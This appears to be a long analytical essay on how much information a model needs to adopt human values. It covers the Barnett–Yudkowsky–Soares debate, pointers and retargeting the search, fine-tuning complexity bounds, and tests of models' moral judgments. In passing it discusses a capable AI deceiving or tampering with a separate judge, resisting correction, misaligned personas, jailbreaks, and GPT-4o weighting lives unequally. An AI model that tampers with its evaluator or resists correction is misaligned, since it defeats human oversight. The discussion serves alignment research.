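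The comparison to perpetual motion assumes what is in dispute. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but nothing known rules out giving an AI a chosen goal, and post-training already changes what models do in predictable ways. Barnett also thought that Yudkowsky's reply didn't refute his narrower point, because if it is hard to give an AI any goal at all, the complexity of human values isn't the reason.

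One participant asked what fact about GPT-4's inner workings would show that it only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Another proposed a behavioural test. A system *knows* how to act well if it does so when given a strong enough incentive, and it *cares* if it does so in whatever circumstances people can practically arrange. Language models usually act well after a simple request, so by this definition they care to some extent.

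A third participant, more sympathetic to MIRI, was willing to say that current models care about our preferences. He said the problem was always to make *powerful* AI care *robustly*, meaning that it has no competing concerns and that its caring extends correctly to new situations and survives much stronger optimization. I think this is the best version of the distinction because he also said what would change his mind, which is developers being able to make models that resist jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

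Yudkowsky also objected to the choice of goal. He wouldn't want a superintelligence to pursue a language model's picture of human moral talk. He would rather give it goals such as corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown, and he said these are absent from the training data because humans don't have them as values. The reply was that humans write about them. A model can learn a concept from people who describe it without practising it, as it learns about sainthood. But descriptions of corrigibility are much rarer than descriptions of kindness, so the model's concept of it may well be poorer.

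### Whether reality corrects preferences

Bensinger argued that beliefs should be much easier to instil than preferences because reality "bites back" against false beliefs. To give an AI an accurate picture of the world economy, you can teach it good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge instead of typing in millions of economic facts. It works out the rest by correcting its beliefs when they lead to failed predictions. There is no such shortcut for making the AI *value* a particular state of the economy, because it can value something else entirely and predict just as well. Complexity therefore multiplies the difficulty of instilling preferences in a way that it doesn't for beliefs.

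An obvious objection is that training bites back against whatever its designers choose to penalize. If half of the training examples reward good conduct, bad conduct costs the system as much as bad predictions do. Bensinger answered with an imagined AI that is supposed to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe while also being good at Atari games. Getting better at one game tends to make it better at other games, but getting better at games does nothing to make it care about diamonds. And if training instils half the goal, so that the AI now likes carbon atoms, the half it has exerts no pull towards the rest. (He also raised the case of an AI that produces diamonds only to serve some other goal, which belongs with deceptive goals.)

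His opponent thought the claim about half-learned goals was wrong, because a system that has learned "don't lie" but not the exception for lying to Nazis will make a mistake on some training example, and training will correct it. As the large mistakes disappear, training corrects smaller ones, just as a simulated robot first learns to stumble forward and then to walk cleanly.

Both are right, but about different cases. People can correct a model only while someone can set the example and judge the answer. If an AI destroyed the world, no one would be left to give it a low grade. Prediction has an advantage here because the next word of a document is always available as a free check.

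But the idea of a half-acquired goal also assumes that the AI builds its preferences from separate pieces. If training instead attaches its behaviour to a concept already formed in pretraining, the AI acquires the rule against lying together with the exception for lying to Nazis, along with the errors in the model's concept. Acquiring the concept as a whole is the main change a pointer would make, and it is why a small amount of post-training might settle many cases it didn't include.

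### Phoning a friend

Bensinger isn't impressed by a short program that asks GPT-4 what is good. A program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers the same question is also short, but nobody thinks it solves any part of alignment, and it wouldn't if it called a moral philosopher instead.

The example does show that a short description is not very useful by itself. On a machine with access to the telephone network, the stranger's judgments have low relative complexity because the stranger supplies nearly all the information. If GPT-4 is more useful than the stranger, the reason must be something other than program length.

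Several people distinguished using a pretrained model's concepts from asking a stranger on the telephone. The stranger doesn't know the context of the decision, can't take in all of it, and thinks too slowly to be consulted at every step. The model's concepts are inside the system that developers are training. One participant compared this to consulting a person who is as clever as you are, plugged directly into your brain, and able to reuse your whole train of thought.

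The strength of this answer depends on how developers use the model. It holds if they fine-tune a pretrained model, which, unlike the stem cells in the earlier analogy, already contains the concepts they want to use. If they keep the judge separate, as in the program that prompts a model for a rating from 0 to 100, the arrangement is much closer to a telephone call. A separate judge still has advantages, since it can rate millions of answers and is usually made from the same kind of pretrained model as the system it rates. But it remains outside that system, so a sufficiently capable AI could try to deceive or tamper with it, a danger that Yudkowsky illustrates with a human pressing a reward button. Barnett replied that evaluating a plan is easier than devising one, and that people can use tools with no goals of their own to help them evaluate.

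This makes Barnett's argument a little weaker than the one his defenders gave. He argued from a function that people can call, which is the arrangement most vulnerable to Bensinger's comparison. His defenders' appeal to concepts inside the network answers the comparison, but those concepts are less accessible than a callable function because nobody can simply read them off the weights.

### Soares's concession

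In a separate discussion in 2023, Soares, one of the older argument's main defenders, conceded that it had described complexity badly and called the phrase "algorithmic complexity" misleading. For an AI whose preferences somebody can specify in a stable way, he wrote, the important question is whether the right concept is simple in terms of the AI's own concepts, which it forms from everything it has observed. Human values might be complex for an ordinary computer but simple for that AI, which is the distinction between K(V) and K(V | M). They would then not be much of an obstacle. In that case, Soares would say that value was complex after all but that this turned out not to matter much, though he wouldn't object if someone else preferred to say that value had turned out to be simple.

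Soares didn't expect things to go that way, and he explained why with an analogy to monkeys. Monkeys behave in ways that spread their genes, and some of their instincts lead them to make sacrifices for about two children or eight cousins, roughly the numbers at which the shared genes balance the loss. But a monkey has no concept of genetic fitness, so you couldn't make it pursue fitness by pointing at that concept in its head. A language model that voices decent moral intuitions may similarly lack any clean concept of what is worth pursuing. Soares had a demanding concept in mind, similar to what Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer), but extended to all sentient beings.

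The person he was debating replied that monkeys can't understand genetic fitness at all, while a language model can explain human values and even the theory of extrapolated volition. A closer parallel to the monkey would be a model that is rewarded for funny jokes but doesn't understand humour. It would learn to repeat a few popular jokes and fail with any new audience. A model that understood humour would have a much better chance of being funny elsewhere. Most people have no clean concept of extrapolated volition, but they do have a rougher idea of human values, which a model could learn from them.

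The reply works against the monkey analogy but not against a second point that Soares made. A model that has learned what people value will also have learned what they *think* they value, and what their choices reveal, including moral failings that they don't endorse. A pointer has to pick the right one of these. This takes few bits, because ten are enough to choose among a thousand candidates. But whoever chooses has to recognize the right candidate, and the training examples may fit several of them equally well.

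When Barnett pressed him on what GPT-4 couldn't do, Soares said that the hard part of specifying values was singling out something that stays good when a superintelligence pursues it. It had never been knowing that you should call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. He didn't think ordinary people could single out such a thing directly, but he thought careful people could do it indirectly, by specifying a process of reflection and deferring to its result. Asked for a prediction, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models, trained this way, to come up with an idea like extrapolated volition, though he admitted that this tests the relevant ability only loosely.

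In the same exchange, Soares said that learning human values isn't all that hard if indirection works, and that most of the difficulty lies in getting an AI to aim at anything. So he and Barnett were closer on how hard values are to specify than their tone implies. They still disagreed about what the indirection should point to. Soares thought that pointing a superintelligence at a language model's idea of human reflection would be significantly worse than pointing it at careful humans, because small flaws in the model would grow as the reflection went on.

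Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also accepted relative complexity as the right measure, but he objected that a better model makes unwanted goals easier to specify too.

### Alignment by default

*Alignment by Default*, a 2020 essay by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, makes a stronger claim than Barnett's. It describes how an AI might come to have human values as its goal without any special effort. Wentworth starts from what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to some of the same concepts. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, summarise almost everything about them that matters to something across the room. Any mind that has to predict the room will find it efficient to use those numbers. "Tree" may be a natural concept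 for the same reason.

If human values are a natural abstraction, a large predictive model will learn a concept of them because it helps predict people. When developers then train the model further on imperfect examples of good behaviour, adopting that concept may be the easiest way for it to do well, since the concept is already there and fits most of the examples. Wentworth presented this only as a possibility. It could fail if another concept in the model, such as what human graders approve of, fits the examples better.

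Human values are much less clearly natural in this sense than trees are. The general concept of what an agent wants seems natural, since anything that predicts agents will need it. But people are inconsistent and often confused about what they want, so the concept may not pick out anything definite when applied to them. Two minds could agree that humans have values and still disagree about many cases. Rough agreement would be enough for a short specification of kindness, but it would not guarantee that the specification matches what people would want on reflection.

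### Where a pointer would go

So far we have considered only a pointer's description length. In a real network, a pointer has to be some physical change, and there are several candidates. The simplest is text in the model's input, such as "be kind", which takes 56 bits. This text doesn't change the weights, so other text may override it.

A pointer could also be a direction in the network's internal state. At each step, one layer of a medium-sized model passes on a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and researchers have found that adding a fixed list to it can push the output towards a chosen concept. At 16 bits a number, the added list takes 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. If a correctly labelled catalogue of a million such directions already existed, 20 bits would be enough to choose one. But making a concept more prominent in a model's output doesn't necessarily make it the model's goal.

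Writing a goal into a system requires a place to put it. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has one, the future function, but the designers of a language model set aside no part of it for goals. Soares argued that nobody knows of a slot in a language model that holds its preferences, and that if there were one, nobody would know what to write in it.

Wentworth proposed in 2022 that more capable systems may develop such a slot. A system that solves many kinds of problem probably contains a general search procedure, which must solve smaller problems on the way to solving a large one. To plan a journey, for example, you have to search for a ticket and then for your passport. Because the procedure has to accept a new target each time, the target should be an input that someone could change. Wentworth's plan, which he called retargeting the search, is to use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside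 networks, to find the search procedure and the desired concept, and then make that concept the procedure's permanent target. This would take very few bits, most of them to specify where the procedure and the concept are.

One version of this plan doesn't require researchers to understand the search procedure. They would keep the system's model of the world, discard the rest, including any goals the system had formed, and train a new decision-making part with a concept in that world model as its target. They might also write the search by hand. The target could be doing what the user means instead of human values, and that concept might be easier to locate.

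This argument requires the system to store a concept in one place, where a change affects everything that depends on it. Early evidence was discouraging. A method called ROME edits single facts in a language model's weights. When researchers used it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Edits to a model's knowledge of cheese in general also failed to carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The edits may have missed the place where the model combines its knowledge, or such a place may form only in more capable systems. But if a concept is spread out, writing a pointer to kindness may change how a model talks about kindness and leave much of its behavior unchanged.

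An agent built around a language model does have a place for its goal. A program calls the model repeatedly, records its plans, and carries out the actions it chooses, and the goal is in the text that the program shows the model on every call. People can read and change that text, which is about as close to Barnett's picture as present technology comes. But the agent is only as reliable as the model's tendency to follow the text, which comes from post-training and is stored in the weights. Ordinary training lets people instill a goal without knowing where it is stored, but they can't look up afterwards which goal they instilled.

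### The dispute since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares still argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement that the difficulty lies in what an AI comes to want. Their main comparison is with evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy, even though they understand nutrition. MIRI's *The Problem* (February 2025), an online introduction to the same case, presents AI as a threat of human extinction.

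*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, argues that a system trained only to predict should turn out to be a predictor with no aims of its own, and that this has stayed true as models have grown. Evidence from language models has led its author to lower the estimated chance that prediction alone would produce a misaligned agent from 5–10% to 1–5%. If that is right, a pretrained model is a fairly safe place to store concepts, and post-training doesn't have to remove an existing goal.

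The same essay reports that the main problem in practice has instead been misaligned personas. A pretrained model can imitate many characters, and training can accidentally bring out a bad one. The essay calls the cases so far the easy version, because people can readily verify that these personas are misaligned. A defender of the optimistic view replied that the problem won't get much harder, because personas come from human writing and have human abilities, and there is hardly any text in which a real misaligned superintelligence speaks, so it would take a lot of selection to get one. Even on this view, pretraining has supplied the concept of a swindler as well as that of an honest man, and a short pointer could pick out either.

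## Measuring how much information a model needs to adopt a behaviour

Nobody can compute K(V | M), but every successful fine-tune gives an upper bound on the complexity of some behaviour relative to the model it started from. Researchers have collected these bounds since 2020, mostly for practical reasons, such as reducing the storage needed for many specialised copies of one model. The behaviours were mostly ones a computer can score, like solving school mathematics problems, and none comes close to a system of values.

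### Three kinds of upper bound

Intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of trainable numbers that suffices to reach a set share of full fine-tuning performance. To estimate it, researchers freeze the pretrained weights θ₀ and write every permitted change to them as

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where v is a list of d adjustable numbers and P is a fixed random rule that spreads them over all the weights. They train v for various values of d and keep the smallest d that works. A program for the resulting behaviour has to contain v, a seed from which a computer can regenerate P, and a short script. At 32 bits a number, that is 32d bits plus a little.

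The method works for the same reason that a random line through a room will usually hit a large sheet of paper but miss another random line. A random d-dimensional slice through the space of all possible weights will usually miss the good settings unless they fill all but about d of the space's dimensions. If 200 numbers are enough, the task constrains only about 200 of the model's hundreds of millions of degrees of freedom.

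Adapter rank measures something similar. A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that W′ = W + BA. The rank is the number of independent directions in which BA can change W. At rank 1, A and B are just two lists of numbers. The adapter computes how closely the layer's input lines up with A, and adds that multiple of B to the output. For a matrix of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the cost is

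4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 numbers

8,192 × 16 bits = 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes

The full matrix takes up 34 megabytes, about two thousand times as much as its rank-1 adapter. But a language model contains hundreds of matrices, and engineers usually adapt most of them. Rank-1 adapters on 200 matrices of this size would take up 26 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes. Rank is therefore only a rough measure of how much information a fine-tune can store, unless we also know how many matrices have adapters and how precisely the numbers are stored.

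The number of training examples gives an upper bound on the information a model needs to adopt a behaviour, because a program can contain the examples and repeat the training. The program can use the model's predictions to compress the examples. Arithmetic coding stores a text in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the model assigns to the text, so a predictable sentence takes very few bits.

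All three methods give an upper bound on the same quantity, so the smallest figure is the tightest bound. Their figures can differ greatly for the same fine-tune.

### Results from 2020 and 2023

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the first of these measures to language models. One task, MRPC, is to judge whether two sentences paraphrase each other. RoBERTa-Large, a model with a few hundred million parameters, needed only 207 trainable numbers to reach 90% of the score it reached with every weight trained. At 32 bits each, those numbers take up 6,624 bits, less than a kilobyte. A larger task, judging whether two questions are duplicates, needed 774 numbers.

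The 90% threshold is less demanding than it sounds. If full fine-tuning scores 85% on MRPC, the threshold is 76.5%. A program that always answers yes scores about 67%, because about two-thirds of the MRPC pairs are paraphrases.

The trend across models is more informative than any one figure. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured six tasks every 10,000 steps. The number of trainable numbers needed for each task kept falling, although none of the tasks was part of the pretraining. Larger models also needed fewer. Aghajanyan and colleagues interpreted intrinsic dimension as the description length of a task relative to the pretrained model. Under that interpretation, their results are early evidence that relative complexity falls as pretraining goes on, at least for ordinary language tasks.

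In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style or format to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen pairs of questions and answers, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges then compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems. The judges rated its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%.

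The thousand examples contained about 750,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. If the pretrained model could encode each token in 3 bits, a plausible rate, the whole set would take 2.25 million bits, or about 280 kilobytes. Fine-tuning changed all 65 billion weights, which would take 130 gigabytes to store at 16 bits each. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the complexity of the same behaviour, but the first is nearly half a million times smaller.

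LIMA also gives a little evidence about behaviour closer to values. Only 13 of its training examples showed how to refuse a harmful request. The model answered safely on 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but on only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirteen examples were evidently too few to teach it to judge when not to help, although a thousand were enough to teach it the manner of a helpful assistant. Both the 13 examples and the 10 malicious prompts are very small samples.

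### Task complexity

The superficial alignment hypothesis was hard to test because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "style". Some researchers supported it by counting examples and others by counting parameters, while critics pointed to tasks on which performance kept improving with more training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made these arguments comparable by asking how long a program has to be to make a pretrained model adopt a behaviour.

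They define a task T by a set of possible inputs, a set of possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each answer. For school mathematics, an input might be a question about three apples and two oranges, and the answer "five" scores 1. The score of a program P is its average over inputs drawn from the distribution. The complexity of the task at score δ is then

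C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

If the program may also use the weights θ of a pretrained model, free of charge, this becomes

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

and the information that the model contains about the task is the difference,

I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

A higher δ can never lower the complexity, because any program that scores 90% also reaches 80%. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole trade-off between program length and score, rather than set a threshold for how low C(T_δ | θ) must be to count as superficial.

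They measured only C(T_δ | θ). Estimating C(T_δ) would require a good short program that solves mathematics problems without a pretrained model, and nobody has one. So the difference, I(T_δ; θ), has been defined but not estimated.

To measure a program's length, they take the machine to be a Python interpreter with all the usual software libraries installed, so the libraries don't count towards the length. The length is the size on disk of the script plus anything it loads, such as a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or the weights of an adapter. The scripts take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. Hiding the answer in a new library would cheat this measure, which is an example of the choice-of-machine problem, but they avoided doing so.

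The experiments used three open models, each from the end of its first stage of pretraining: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo3 (7 billion and 32 billion). The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; translation from English to French; and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "do not use commas".

On GSM8K, the unmodified models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits raised the 32-billion-parameter model to 72.2%. The script sizes suggest that at least 2,832 of those bits are code, leaving at most about 1,500 for the prompt or examples that produced the improvement. On translation, 3,992 bits similarly raised Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a reference.

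Higher scores required much longer programs. The 32-billion-parameter model reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes, the size of a single photograph in a well-known image collection. That program is about 275 times as long as the one that scored 72.2%. Even the longest programs did not score much higher than 78.4%. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, small sets of training examples among those of medium length, and adapters among the longest.

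If values are like mathematics in this respect, a model may need very little information to adopt a rough version of them and much more to adopt a refined one. One could define a value-laden task in the same way, with outcomes as inputs and agreement with considered human judgment as the score. The amount of information needed could then depend more on the choice of δ than on anything else. IFEval is the closest of the three tasks to doing what people want, but a model can follow an instruction to avoid commas without understanding why the user dislikes them.

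### Pretrained and post-trained models

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints from different stages of training. With randomly initialised weights, nothing they tried got Olmo3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K. After pretraining, the best score was 67.6%. So pretraining made a good score possible, but reaching the model's best score still took a program of 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for GSM8K and 25 million bits (about 3 megabytes) for IFEval. SmolLM3's score on GSM8K levelled off only at about 5 × 10^10 bits (6.2 gigabytes).

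That last figure is probably a very loose bound. Three billion weights at 16 bits each come to 4.8 × 10^10 bits, so a program of this length is a complete new copy of the model. A program could instead contain the training data and repeat the fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that their largest training set compresses to about 3 × 10^7 bits, under 4 megabytes. If a computer can reproduce the training run exactly, a program more than a thousand times shorter should produce the same weights.

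Post-training raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits then improved the score very little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes high performance reachable with a program of less than a kilobyte.

This is where a careless reading of the newer argument could go wrong. The post-training of SmolLM3 used about 150 gigabytes of text and that of Olmo3 about 180. It included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say may partly explain the collapse, and they tested two other tasks for that reason. A program under a kilobyte is short relative to the post-trained model. Relative to the pretrained model, one must add whatever post-training supplied:

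C(T_δ | pretrained) ≤ K(post-trained | pretrained) + C(T_δ | post-trained) + a small constant

The third term gives no information about whether the middle term is small or large. Barnett's argument has this gap, because his short question goes to GPT-4, which OpenAI had already trained on human feedback. The question may work only because post-training had already made the relevant judgments easy to elicit. A designer who has such a model can still use it, but a fair test of whether *pretraining* stored human values in an accessible form starts from a model that nobody has yet trained to be helpful or harmless.

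### Reinforcement learning with a handful of numbers

In 2025 and 2026, researchers were able to use much smaller adapters by switching from imitation to reinforcement learning. *Tina* (2025) describes reasoning models made by training adapters on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, puts the cost at about nine dollars. The survey also covers a study in which adapters trained on human feedback matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter model, and another in which adapters of minimal rank were enough for reinforcement learning. Tina's starting model had already been trained to imitate the output of a stronger reasoning model, so its low cost is measured from a post-trained model rather than a pretrained one.

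Even at rank 1, the smallest possible, an ordinary adapter for Meta's Llama 3 8B has about 3 million trainable numbers. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gets below this limit with a method called TinyLoRA. The method computes the directions in which each weight matrix already acts most strongly, which requires no information beyond the model itself, and combines them using fixed random matrices. Only the coefficients of the combination are trained, and many weight matrices share the same coefficients. With full sharing, a single number can adjust the entire model.

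Using 13 such numbers, they raised the GSM8K score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers occupy 208 bits, or 26 bytes. With 120 numbers, the model reached 95%. A complete program would also need a script, and the shortest one that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used is ten times as long as the 13 numbers, so the script would account for most of the program's length.

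Imitation did much worse. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on worked solutions, the model reached only 83%, and training 120 numbers raised that to 84%. They attribute this to the many details in a worked solution, such as wording and layout. Nothing marks which details matter, so a model that learns by imitation has to store them all. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and each is graded right or wrong, so k attempts at a problem supply at most k bits about what counts as a good answer. Features unrelated to correctness tend to cancel out over many attempts.

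Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge to solve the problems and that the 13 numbers changed only its style, perhaps just by making its answers longer. Their own figures give this some support. In a second set-up, which takes its baseline from earlier work, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The untrained score differs by 12 points between the two set-ups, which suggests that a good part of the gain comes from how the model presents its work. Harder problems left more room for improvement. Averaged over six problem sets, training 13 numbers raised the score from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

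The result also depends heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable numbers as Llama models for the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining included similar problems. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) checked this over 2,098 training runs on ten models, including pretrained models not yet tuned as assistants. With four trainable numbers or fewer, reinforcement learning changed the scores of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B by at most 1.9 points. On a set of competition-style problems, the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B gained 6.9 points with four numbers, 16.9 with 256, and 28.5 with an ordinary adapter of 81 million.

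A very small amount of information is enough to make a pretrained model adopt a behaviour when the model is already close to producing it, and three of these four models were not. Whether each model is close to behaving kindly is a separate question, and we can't infer the answer from mathematics.

### Short programs and new cases

A short description has one advantage that matters for alignment whatever the task. A program of a few thousand bits cannot contain the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems, so if it does well on them, it has to be using something more general. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. With high probability, a fine-tuned model's average score on new problems is at least its score on the training problems minus

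(1 + 1/√n) × √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/ε)) / 2m )

Here C is the length of the change to the model in bits, m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled for each, and ε is the chance that the guarantee fails. Grading only a sample of the problems adds a further small term. The mathematics data had 456,285 problems, with 64 answers sampled for each graded problem. If C is 5,000 bits and ε is 5%, the penalty is about 7 percentage points. If C is 48 million bits, the size of a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3 8B, the penalty is nearly 700 points, so the guarantee is worthless.

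The compressed models were small enough that, in four fields including programming and general knowledge, the guaranteed score was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's score.

The guarantee covers only new problems from the same source as the training problems. According to the older argument, trouble will come on problems unlike any in training, and a short description gives no formal guarantee there. A short description does rule out one kind of failure, in which the model has only memorized the approved answers.

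### Describing a behaviour and finding it

These lengths don't include the work of finding the program. Zhu and colleagues take advantage of this by first training a large adapter with reinforcement learning, then using it as a teacher for a tiny one, and finally rounding each number in the tiny adapter to one of five levels, or about 2.3 bits. The tiny version is on average 14,796 times more compressible than its teacher and keeps 84–97% of the teacher's performance. The short program exists whether or not a teacher is used, but the teacher makes it much easier to find. Without the teacher, the guaranteed score falls by 15% on average.

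Morris and colleagues also needed many graded attempts to find their 208 bits. They went through 7,500 problems three times and sampled four solutions to each, which makes 90,000 attempts per training run. They tried seven learning rates with three random seeds each, so choosing one adapter size could take about 1.9 million attempts. Kulkarni and colleagues reduced the number of attempts by replacing reinforcement learning with Bayesian optimization, which tries a setting of the numbers being tuned, counts how many problems the model solves, and fits a statistical curve to decide what to try next. Averaged over four model families, it surpassed reinforcement learning's final score after about 2,000 solutions, while a typical reinforcement-learning run generated 101,000. However, that final score was only about one point above the starting score, and Bayesian optimization did worse than reinforcement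 learning when there were 64 or more numbers to set.

All these searches had a reliable grader. There are 2^208 possible settings of 208 bits, about 4 × 10^62, which is too many to try. The search succeeds because partly right settings score better than the rest, and because mathematics problems come with an answer key. For human values, the lack of an answer key may be the main difficulty. A 208-bit pointer to the right concept of goodness could exist in a present-day model, but a designer who couldn't grade candidates would have no way to identify it. Barnett's callable judge could do some of the grading, but the grades would be only as accurate as the judge.

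Finzi and colleagues define epiplexity as the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. It is a better guide than Kolmogorov complexity to what a real training run can learn. But it does not distinguish structure that is relevant to a given task from structure that isn't, so if the text of the internet had high epiplexity, we still would not know how much of that structure concerned kindness.

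The figures are also only upper bounds. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to shorten their programs by combining stored examples with a few trained parameters, but it didn't help. They don't know whether their programs are already nearly as short as possible or the attempt was poor. Comparing two goals adds to the uncertainty. Suppose somebody finds a 10,000-bit program that makes a model honest and a 15,000-bit program that makes it flatter people. Flattery might still be simpler, because there may be an undiscovered 5,000-bit program for it. Searching equally hard for both programs would make the comparison fairer, but it would still only compare the programs people have found.

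### Yudkowsky's range

TinyLoRA's 208 bits, the 4,358 bits and the 1.2 million bits for GSM8K all fall within Yudkowsky's range of a hundred to a billion bits. This agreement is very weak evidence for his estimate, because the range covers seven orders of magnitude and a measurement would have been unlikely to fall outside it.

If human values take a few tens of thousands of bits relative to a model, an argument that post-training can't instil them has to rest on something other than the number of bits, because both the weights and the training signal have enough capacity. A rank-1 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has room for nearly ten times Yudkowsky's illustrative 13,333 bits, and reinforcement learning on GSM8K can supply up to 90,000 bits of grades in a single run. Even a billion bits would fit in many ordinary adapters.

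Yudkowsky's figure counts bits in a system's preferences, while all these experiments measure behaviour on a test. Any program that reaches a score of δ counts, regardless of what the resulting system would do elsewhere or what it aims at, if anything. This difference hardly matters for GSM8K, where people only want right answers, but it matters a great deal for values. A low C(T_δ | θ) on a test of good conduct would show only that the model needs little additional information to pass the test.

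## How accurately models represent human values, and how much accuracy is needed

Reaching a higher score takes a longer program. For human values, the extra length would come from corrections to the model's own concept of what is good, because a pointer to that concept is the same length whatever accuracy the designer demands.

Suppose a model judges a million cases and gets 5% of them wrong. If the errors follow no pattern, marking which verdicts to reverse takes about

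1,000,000 × H(0.05) ≈ 286,000 bits

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the number of bits per case needed to mark errors that occur at rate p. That is 36 kilobytes, far more than a pointer of a few hundred bits. A designer who can tolerate the errors pays none of it. Corrections are also cheap if the errors follow a rule. If the model always sides with American opinion, for example, one sentence of instruction might fix most of its mistakes, provided somebody has noticed the rule.

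### Two meanings of "human values"

Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who hands him box A does what he asked but doesn't get him what he wants. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

People arguing about language models use "human values" to mean either stated values or idealized values. Stated values are what people say when asked what they care about or what they would do in some situation. Idealized values are what people would endorse after ideal reflection, which is roughly Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. GPT-4 can supply stated values. One participant in the debate over Barnett's argument thought that supplying idealized values would take original moral thinking, about as hard as making new scientific discoveries, though he also doubted that the idea of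 idealized values is coherent. Yudkowsky was clearly writing about idealized values in 2008, when he argued that no set of training examples could fully define the category "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to argue about them before classifying them.

Barnett granted the distinction but pointed out that Yudkowsky's own advice was to start with an AI that carries out a limited task. Curing cancer without killing the patients requires knowing which side effects people would object to, but not a complete account of the good. Yudkowsky thought this restriction might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Stated values are probably most of what a designer needs for a limited task, so Barnett's evidence is relevant there. It is much less relevant to an AI that is supposed to settle the long-term future.

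Alignment researchers mostly study stated values, often without saying so. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use people's preferences as a stand-in. Nobody can grade a model directly against idealized values, because nobody has the correct answers to compare with the model's.

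### What the tests have found

In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. Where a rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study, most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

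Cheung and her colleagues then compared models with and without chatbot fine-tuning, and concluded that the fine-tuning had probably caused these biases. If so, a chatbot's answers may understate how accurate the pretrained model's concepts are. A bias towards "no" is also systematic, so it is easy to correct by asking each question a second time with the meanings of "yes" and "no" swapped and comparing the answers.

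Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, also in 2025, looked for values inside the network. They made models choose between many pairs of outcomes and used the choices to fit a number to each outcome, representing how much the model valued it. Simple readouts of a model's internal state could predict these numbers, and larger models chose more consistently. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which hardly anyone would endorse. The same model can presumably report that most people think lives count equally. A pointer to the representation behind the model's forced choices would therefore give a very different goal from a pointer to its representation of what most people think.

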